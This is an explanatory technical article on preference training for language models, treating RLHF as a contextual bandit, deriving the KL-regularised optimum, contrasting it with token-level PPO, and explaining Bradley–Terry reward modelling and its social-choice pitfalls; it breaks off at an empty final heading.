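# Contextual bandit and classification methods for learning which language model responses people prefer

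## Choosing a response as a one-step decision

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and sampling one. Training on large amounts of text makes the output fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is not necessarily a good answer. Developers therefore add a training phase in which people, or programs standing in for them, judge the model's responses, and an algorithm makes the responses they rate highly more likely. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

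Most preference training for language models is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a context, chooses one action, and observes the reward of that action only. Here the context is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the reward is a single score. The next prompt does not depend on earlier prompts or responses, whereas reinforcement learning in general deals with long chains of decisions, such as a robot's moves, where each affects the next. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trace the name to a gambler playing slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who learns only what the chosen arm pays.

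*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its set-up as a bandit. The environment presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this formulation has no later state that depends on the action and needs no discount factor to trade present reward against future reward. It works only if the response doesn't influence which prompt comes next, a condition Cai (2025) states explicitly in *One Framework to Rule Them All*. A conversation in which the user replies to the model's answer doesn't meet this condition, unless each turn is treated as a fresh problem. Generating a response can also be described in finer detail as a token-level Markov decision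 process (MDP), in which each token is a separate action.

The language model is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. Although the model generates y token by token, the policy is a distribution over whole responses, and π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training, and the training limits how far the policy moves from it. The reward r(x,y) is the response's score, which may come from a person, a verifier (a program that marks answers right or wrong), or a reward model (a second model trained on human or AI judgements to output a score). Data are on-policy when the responses come from the current policy rather than an older version, another model or a human writer.

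### What the learner finds out

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their rewards, which are hidden from the learner at the start, are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the less likely a response is, the higher its reward.

In supervised learning, the learner is given the correct answer, D, and can train on it directly. If the score measures closeness to the correct answer, the learner can also compute the scores of A, B and C without more feedback. Under bandit feedback, the model must first produce a response, say B, and then receives a score for it, say 1. This doesn't show whether 1 is a good score for this prompt or what C would have earned. With four responses, the model could try the rest, but real output spaces are too large for that. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation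 with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts the number of possible outputs at about 10^94 for a twenty-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, and the system tests exactly one of them.

A person can also compare responses without scoring them. If they pick C over B, the choice shows that they prefer C but not by how much. A bandit problem with this kind of feedback is called a dueling bandit. People can also compare more than two responses at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four, and the InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the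 logistic function of their reward difference.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy ran a small machine translation test that shows how much performance is lost with weaker feedback. They took a system built on the proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary by reordering its candidate translations. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts overlap with a human reference translation. The unadapted system scored 0.2579, and a system with full in-domain information scored 0.2854. A bandit method that learned from one score per sentence reached 0.2705, and a dueling method reached 0.2731, so partial feedback closed roughly half of the gap. The dueling method's small lead does not show that comparisons are the better signal, because it received two evaluations per sentence and the bandit method received one. The feedback was also simulated by a program that computed BLEU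 against reference translations the learner never saw.

The usual argument for asking real people for comparisons is that they are easier to give than scores. Ziegler and colleagues report that in early experiments their labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two methods directly and found less of a difference. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Correcting for each rater's harshness or leniency raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Raters agreed with their own earlier judgements somewhat more on pairs (0.51 against 0.40),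 but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. This is one small study of translation, and it may not carry over to open-ended chat, where it is harder to say what a "4" means. Still, it suggests that the case for comparisons is weaker than their near-universal use implies.

### The objective and its optimum

If reward were all that mattered, the best policy in the four-response example would answer D every time. In practice the reward is usually an imperfect measurement, and developers want to keep most of what the reference model already does well. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from it:

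maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy. The second term is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the policy can give a response that the reference model cannot. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and the coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

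Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from putting all its probability on a few responses and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution. Responses to one prompt do not affect another, so one can solve for each prompt separately and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

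Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is maximized only at π = π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

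For the four responses at β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009, which sum to Z = 4.70. Dividing by Z gives the first four entries in the β = 1 row below. The other rows show the results for other values of β.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
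| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

Each additional unit of reward requires more divergence from the reference model than the last. The first 0.55 of improvement requires 0.14 nats, and the last 0.31 requires 0.90. At β = 1, the optimum has a value of 2.08 − 0.54, or about 1.55 (the terms are rounded). Always answering D has a value of 3 − 2.30 = 0.70, which is less than the 1.00 from leaving the reference model unchanged.

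Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, so π* doesn't change. π* therefore depends on the rewards only through their differences, which are all that can be learned from comparisons. Coverage also matters in practice. It is how much probability the reference model (or a dataset) gives to the responses a better policy would produce. Because the formula multiplies reference probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*, and a very unlikely response can remain rare despite a high reward. If the reference model had given D a probability of 0.001 and A 0.499, the optimum at β = 1 would produce D less than 1 per cent of the time, even with D's reward unchanged.

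The optimal policy is hard to compute from the formula because Z is a sum over every possible response, and even a short sentence has 10^94 possibilities, as in the translation example. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by sampling in a test with a small model and a known reward (the output of a sentiment classifier), and they compared their trained policies with it. Developers usually approximate the optimum, or something like it, from samples. They draw several responses and keep the best, fine-tune on the good ones, train the policy as a classifier of preferences, or adjust it by policy gradients.

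### From machine translation to RLHF

Machine translation researchers treated whole outputs as single actions several years before chatbots made the idea familiar, because a person can rate a translation much faster than write one. In bandit structured prediction, a method by Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, the system repeatedly samples one translation of a sentence, receives a loss between 0 and 1, and adjusts its weights in proportion to the loss to make that translation less likely. Individual updates are very noisy, but on average they move the weights in the direction that reduces expected loss.

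Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, described such algorithms as working on "one-state MDPs with context", another name for contextual bandits. Their version that learns from pairwise preferences converged fastest on both tasks, translation and marking noun phrases, which they attributed to less noisy updates. The models were still linear. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks. They gained 4.08 BLEU points (on a 0–100 scale) when adapting a French–English system to news commentary and 5.89 when adapting it to transcripts of TED talks, again from simulated feedback.

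Their networks needed a warm start from pretraining, which kept the policy from spreading its probability so evenly that it tried outputs at random, or concentrating it so sharply that it kept offering the same few. RLHF depends on its pretrained reference model for much the same reason.

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a competition on this problem. Because human ratings might be noisier than BLEU, Nguyen and colleagues distorted simulated scores in 2017 to resemble human ones. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 still left a gain of at least one BLEU point on the sentences used for learning. Adding as much variance as they found in real ratings cut the gain by about 30 per cent. These results are encouraging but limited, because ordinary supervised training on the same sentences improved the system more than the ratings did on unseen Chinese–English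 text.

An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that real users gave to translated product titles on an e-commerce site had failed, and Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They collected their 800 rated translations under more careful conditions and used them to train a reward estimator, a model that predicts the rating of a translation nobody has rated. Training the translation system against this estimator improved it by more than one BLEU point. A person rates only the one translation displayed, but the estimator can score any number of candidates for the same sentence. The learner is therefore no longer limited to one score per context, although human ratings remain scarce.

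RLHF also descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) identify as its origin in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two groups introduced that approach independently in 2011, and others later applied it to simulated robots and video games. Ziegler and colleagues drew on both lines of work to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked people to choose among options, as in the work on control and games, and cited the earlier translation experiments with human rewards. People preferred continuations from a model trained with 5,000 human choices to those from the original model 86 per cent of the time. Summarization took 60,000 choices and went less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Collecting judgements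 on-policy, meaning on the current model's output as training continued, helped with summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time to one trained only with judgements of the original model's output. On-policy data made no noticeable difference for the style tasks.

InstructGPT applied the same scheme to GPT-3 and to the much wider range of requests that customers sent. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. The reference model was now a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and the final objective added a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses over those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between this training and the earlier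 interactive translation systems. That seems right for the basic loop of sampling, scoring and updating, but the translation systems had no KL penalty and started from far weaker models.

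## How one-step choice differs from sequential reinforcement learning

Much of the theory and software for training language models uses a token-level MDP instead of a bandit, treating each token as a separate action. For a single response to a single prompt, the two descriptions have the same objective and expected gradient. They differ in the approximations that practical algorithms make and in tasks where something other than the model adds text.

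### Generation as a chain of decisions

An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. *From r to Q* (2024) formally defines the token-level MDP, in which the state s_t is the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, y_t, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode starts from a prompt in the dataset and runs until the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The number of steps, T, is the horizon. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) sets the reward to r(x,y) on the end-of-sequence token and to 0 on every other token.

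The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return if the current policy continues from state s. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, V(s) is the average final score of the model's possible completions of a partial response, weighted by their probability. The advantage of a token is the expected return after adding it minus V(s), so it measures how much better that token is than the model's average choice at that point.

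Suppose the four responses A, B, C and D from the earlier example are the two-token sequences uu, uv, vu and vv. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The value of the prompt alone is the average reward, 1.00. The value falls to 0.43 if the first token is u and rises to 2.33 if it is v, so opening with v has an advantage of 1.33. If the model then adds u to complete C, that token has an advantage of 2 − 2.33 = −0.33, because adding v instead would have earned a reward of 3.

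The two advantages sum to 1.00, which is C's reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Advantages always sum to this difference when the only reward comes at the end, because each token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and the intermediate values cancel. A method that treats C as a single action gives both tokens the same advantage of 1.00.

### When the chain reduces to one choice

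The token-level MDP reduces to a bandit if appending a token is deterministic, nothing outside the model intervenes during generation, and the reward arrives only at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness then comes from the policy. Sampling tokens one at a time is therefore the same as drawing one complete response from π(y|x).

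A walking robot's foot may slip, so its controller has to measure where the foot landed before choosing the next movement. A language model receives no such new information between the prompt and the end of its response, because everything added in the meantime is its own output. It can therefore choose the whole response at the start without any disadvantage. Kaufmann and colleagues see the main appeal of the bandit formulation in the fact that the learner doesn't have to explore how the environment reacts to its actions and only has to find out which responses score well.

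The condition on rewards is stricter than necessary. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) allows a reward at every step and defines the reward of a response as their sum. If a learner received only this sum, the optimal policy would be the same, but the learner would no longer know how much reward came from each step. This equivalence holds only without discounting. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) likewise includes a discount factor of 1 in its account of how RLHF becomes a contextual bandit.

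### The gradient identity

Policy gradient methods change the model's weights in the direction that increases expected reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so for whole responses

∇E[r(x,y)] = E[ r(x,y)·∇log π(y|x) ]

Averaging the expression in brackets over sampled responses gives the REINFORCE estimator, the simplest policy gradient method. Because π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

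log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t|s_t)

Substituting the sum into the gradient gives

∇E[r(x,y)] = E[ Σ_t r(x,y)·∇log π(y_t|s_t) ]

Token-level REINFORCE has the same form, except that it multiplies each token's term by G_t, the return from that token onward. If γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, G_t equals r(x,y) for every token, so the two estimators are identical on every sample. Lambert shows that, in code, the bandit view means computing one advantage per response and copying it to all its tokens.

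Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. A bandit method can use one baseline per prompt, while a token-level method can use a different one for each prefix, such as V(s_t). Neither choice changes the expected gradient. The next-token probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(y_t|s_t) over possible next tokens is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that depends only on the prefix.

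The choice of baseline affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. In the two-token example, the gradient for the logit of an opening v (the number that the network converts into that token's probability) has an expected value of 0.40 with any baseline. The variance of an estimate from one sampled response is 0.70 with no baseline and 0.17 after subtracting the prompt's average reward. Using the value function as the baseline gives the same 0.17, because before the first token it equals that average. The variance falls to 0.12 only if the exact value after the opening token also replaces the sampled reward. Most of the reduction comes from a baseline that needs no model of partial responses, although the extra reduction from using such a model could be larger for responses of hundreds of tokens.

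### Where PPO puts the reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, uses the token-level description. In the standard set-up, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe it, the discount factor is 1 and the reward model's score counts only on the end-of-sequence token. Every token also carries its share of the KL penalty:

r_t = −β·log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) for every token before the last

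r_T = r(x,y) − β·log( π(y_T|s_T) / π_ref(y_T|s_T) ) for the last token

The per-token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, so the total reward is r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The average of this reward is the KL-penalized objective that a bandit method would maximise.

A three-token response with a score of 2, β = 0.1 and log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 has token rewards of −0.05, 0.02 and 1.97. The second token's reward is positive because the policy was less likely than the reference model to choose that token. A single token's log-ratio can be negative even though the KL divergence can't. The returns from the first, second and third tokens onward are 1.94, 1.99 and 1.97.

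All three tokens thus receive nearly the same signal, and the differences reflect only distance from the reference model. Although the reward is assigned token by token, it doesn't indicate the quality of individual tokens. PPO therefore has to rely on its estimate of the value function to tell a good token from a bad one within the same response. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary here, and that it makes more sense to treat the whole generation as a single action.

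### Why practical algorithms still differ

PPO cannot compute V exactly, so it trains another network, the critic, to predict it. According to *Efficient RLHF* (2023), the critic in the standard method starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO then estimates each token's advantage by combining critic predictions with the rewards that actually followed:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

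The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors do not bias the gradient. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the critic's prediction for the next state in place of the eventual outcome, which is called bootstrapping. This reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. In the two-token example, if the critic wrongly valued the opening v at 0 instead of 2.33, bootstrapping would give v, the better opening, an advantage of −1 and make it less likely.

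Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The training reward was highest at 1 and fell with each lower value. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradient is much less noisy than that of a policy that starts at random, and reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias. The results cover only training reward on one dataset. They are good evidence against heavy bootstrapping in this kind of task, but a better critic or a task with longer responses could change the result.

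PPO also departs from the whole-response gradient when it reuses data, taking several update steps on a batch sampled from an older policy, π_old. To correct for the change in policy, a bandit method would multiply each response's term by a single ratio, π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), which is the product of the per-token ratios. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings*, an online tutorial, warns that this product can become very large or close to zero even when each factor is close to 1. For a response of 500 tokens, ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 145, and ratios of 0.99 multiply to less than 0.01.

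PPO avoids the product by using each token's ratio separately. It clips the ratio so that changing a token's probability by more than a set amount, often 20 per cent, does not improve the objective further. In the first case, every token is well inside the limit, although the complete response has become 145 times as likely. The per-token ratios also leave out the change in how often the policy reaches each prefix. If the responses come from the current policy, every ratio is 1 and neither problem arises. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss terms on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning, so the policy evidently stayed close to the one that had produced the data.

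Dividing a response's loss by its number of tokens also breaks the identity, which requires a sum over tokens, so that longer responses contribute more terms. After the division, a 1,000-token response and a 100-token response with the same advantage have the same total weight, so each token in the longer one receives a tenth as much. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would reduce a reward at the end of 500 tokens to 0.7 per cent of its value at the first token, so the model would learn little from the outcome about how to begin a long answer. Yang and colleagues report that γ is commonly 1 for language models, which is possible because every response has a finite length.

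Implementations also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. According to Lambert, many PPO implementations fold it into the reward, as above, while many implementations of GRPO, a newer method, add a separate per-token term to the loss. The whole-response divergence is the same expected sum either way, but the gradients can differ. When the penalty is part of the reward, an early token is penalized for leading to text where the policy strays far from the reference model. A separate loss term usually treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so it omits this effect. Under both conventions, the divergence accumulates with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token answer accumulates 0.5 nats and a 500-token answer 5 nats, so a β that suits short answers may be too strict for long ones.

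### What the equivalence leaves out

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extend the equivalence from gradients to the amount of data needed. They prove a bound on how many comparisons a variant of direct preference optimization needs when each response is a single action. In an appendix, they rewrite the problem token by token, with labels that still compare two complete responses. They remark that this version is statistically identical to the bandit if the whole sequence is treated as one composite action. Their bound therefore applies to it unchanged.

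The bound does not depend on the horizon, but response length still matters through coverage. The bound on the shortfall against any chosen target policy is proportional to √(C/n), apart from factors for the range of the rewards and the number of candidate policies. Here n is the number of comparisons, and C is the average ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference model, taken over the target policy's responses. For a policy that always answers D, C is 10 because the reference model answers D one time in ten. If each token contributes a factor of 1.1, C is about 2.6 for ten tokens and nearly 14,000 for a hundred. Neither the one-step nor the sequential description makes it easy to learn long responses that the reference model rarely produces.

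*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues that the bandit formulation, in which a policy maps prompts to distributions over sentences, fails to capture token-by-token generation. This objection seems weak, because a language model's distribution over sentences is a product of next-token probabilities. The paper puts more weight on another difference, that an MDP can give each token its own reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) similarly objects that a bandit provides no feedback on individual token choices.

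This second complaint is right about the learning signal. In the two-token example, a sample of C raises the probability of its poor second token because the response as a whole beat the average. Samples of D correct the mistake, since they reinforce the better ending twice as strongly, but the learner needs enough samples of both. In longer responses, more tokens share the same score. However, switching to an MDP does not create the missing information. If people judge only complete responses, token rewards have to come from another model or assumption. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Huang and colleagues' equivalence doesn't apply to data with separate judgements of individual steps, which contain information that a single score omits.

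The bandit view also ignores what responses have in common, treating C and D as unrelated actions even though both begin with v. A value function pools experience from all continuations of the same prefix, so sampling C and D shows that v is a promising opening. Neural networks recover part of this benefit even under bandit training, because an update that makes C more likely also makes v more likely, which on balance raises the probability of D. Because appending to a prefix is deterministic, a developer can also return to any prefix and sample several continuations from it, whereas nobody can put a fallen robot back into exactly the state it was in before it fell.

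The bandit description no longer fits when a user replies or a tool returns a result partway through. For example, a model that writes a program, runs a test and repairs whatever failed can't choose the whole text at the start, because the right repair depends on the test's output. REINFORCE still works here if the final reward multiplies the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens, since the probabilities of the tool's tokens don't depend on the model's weights. But the optimum from the bandit problem no longer holds, because reweighting every complete transcript by exp(reward/β) would make lucky test results more likely, which the model can't control. If developers instead treat each turn as a fresh bandit problem, the model gets no credit for a clarifying question that leads to a better answer two turns later.

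The choice between the two views also affects how much memory training needs. PPO usually holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates their combined size at close to four times that of the policy. For a 7-billion-parameter policy stored at two bytes per parameter, that is about 56 gigabytes for the weights alone, and training the policy and the critic takes considerably more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that GRPO removes the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. A verifier can also replace the reward model where answers can be checked.

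Methods without a critic dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues, although some researchers argue that critics help in tasks with long horizons. Many of these critic-free methods are hybrids that sample and score complete responses, as in a bandit, but compute ratios and KL penalties token by token. The table compares the pure one-step and sequential views.

| | Whole response as one action | Token-level MDP |
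|---|---|---|
| Action | A complete response | The next token |
| Feedback | One score or comparison per response | A reward at each step; in standard PPO, only KL penalties before the last token |
| What the learner must explore | Which responses score well | Which tokens lead to good continuations and, if users or tools take part, how they reply |
| Models held in memory | Policy, usually a reference model, and often a reward model | The same, plus a critic |
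| Typical algorithms | Best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, REINFORCE on whole responses | PPO with a critic |

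## Learning a reward model by classifying comparisons

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities. Developers train it on comparisons to predict which of two responses to a prompt a person preferred, which is a binary classification task. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two responses' scores into that prediction.

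### The loss for one comparison

Lambert starts from the model's original form, in which every item has a positive strength and wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. In the four-response example, D has a reward of 3 and C a reward of 2, so D beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

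loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

averaged over all comparisons, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y). The difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses is then θ·(φ_w − φ_l), so fitting the reward model is logistic regression on the difference in features. The regression has no intercept because swapping the two responses must change a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.27. Training the whole network also changes the features, but the loss stays the same.

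Training on a comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the wrong outcome. If D beats C, that probability is 0.5 for a model that scores them equally and about 0.05 for a model that already scores D 3 points higher. If D wins 73 of 100 comparisons with C, the loss is lowest when D scores log(73/27), or about 0.99, above C. If D wins all 100, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and only limits on the network or on training time stop the gap from growing.

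Real datasets almost never compare the same two responses 100 times. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that also uses Bradley–Terry. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A single win or loss is not enough to estimate a response's score, so the network has to infer it from features that the response shares with others. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of fixed text embeddings and few comparisons are very one-sided, the reward differences fitted by a suitable neural network converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

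### Picking the best of a set and ranking it

The same idea extends to a choice among K responses. The probability that response i is the best is

P(i is best) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

which is the softmax function that classifiers use to choose among K classes. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss on people's choices among four continuations. For rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials sum to 31.19, so people pick D with probability 20.09/31.19 = 0.64, C with 0.24, B with 0.09 and A with 0.03. The formula has the same shape as the optimal policy at β = 1, except that it doesn't multiply by the reference model's probabilities.

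A full ranking contains more information than a single pick. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the person chooses the best response, removes it, and repeats this with the rest. The ranking D, C, B, A has probability 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.31, compared with 0.04 if people ranked the four responses at random. With two responses, both formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

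InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into all its pairs and applied the pairwise loss to each. This treats the six pairs from a ranking of four as separate judgements, although they came from a single ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true parameters if people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model, and that the full-ranking loss has smaller variance when there are many rankings. For limited data, however, their error bound has an extra factor of K² for full rankings of K responses, which they suspect is because their proof is loose. They also cite advice that people shouldn't compare more than about seven options at once, whereas InstructGPT's longest rankings had nine responses.

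### What comparisons can't determine

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. For example, the model could score the responses to one prompt between 0 and 3 and the responses to another between 10 and 13. The constant doesn't affect which response a program picks for a given prompt, but if a developer keeps every response above a fixed score, the cut-off may be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to each other, and Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons also produced better reward models.

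The unit of reward is also arbitrary, because it depends on how consistently people choose. If the responses were the same but annotators were more erratic, so that D beat C only 62 per cent of the time, the fitted gap would be 0.5 instead of 1. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. At β = 1, the policy would produce D 24 per cent of the time instead of 43 per cent.

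### Near-duplicates and divided annotators

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and prefers the response with the higher total, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the biases are normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's model, an older model whose curve is nearly the same after rescaling. The exact shape of the noise from these biases therefore matters less than the assumption that every pair of responses has the same kind of noise around one shared set of rewards.

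The softmax adds a requirement known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of choosing D over C can't depend on what else is in the set. In the example they are 2.72 to 1 whether people see two responses or four. If people choose among D, C and a copy of C with one word changed, the softmax predicts that D's share falls from 0.73 to 0.58, because there are now two alternatives to D. But people who see no real difference between C and its copy would still pick D 73 per cent of the time and split the rest between the other two. Fitting a softmax to those choices inflates D's reward relative to C, putting D ahead by 1.69 instead of 1.

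Pairwise comparisons avoid this error, since D beats each copy 73 per cent of the time and the fitted gap remains 1. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) likewise concludes that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairs and tunes a policy to maximise it. However, the paper also concludes that small changes to the query format or the algorithm can lead to undesirable responses.

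Comparing responses in pairs no longer protects against duplicates when annotators disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer a brief answer and 40 per cent prefer a detailed one. With only two responses, the brief answer gets the higher reward. Then someone adds a slightly wordier version of the detailed answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the brief answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The detailed answer wins 70 per cent, because it always beats its wordier copy. The Bradley–Terry fit now gives the detailed answer a reward 0.31 higher than the brief one and predicts that it would win 58 per cent of their direct comparisons, although it actually wins 40 per cent.

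Adding a response to the dataset can reverse how the reward model ranks two others, because the fit ranks responses by their average success against the others in the dataset. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that the fit follows this rule when the form of the reward function is unrestricted. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates the reversal with trained policies and synthetic preferences. With two options, the RLHF policy almost never produced the one that the majority rejected. After the experimenters added a third option, the policy produced that rejected option almost every time.

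One could defend the Borda winner in the example, the detailed answer, as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent rank the brief answer last. But the outcome depends on which other responses are in the dataset. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, that adding copies of existing responses should not change the fitted reward function. Majorities can also prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, a cycle that no single set of rewards can represent.

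### Why an accurate fit can produce a bad policy

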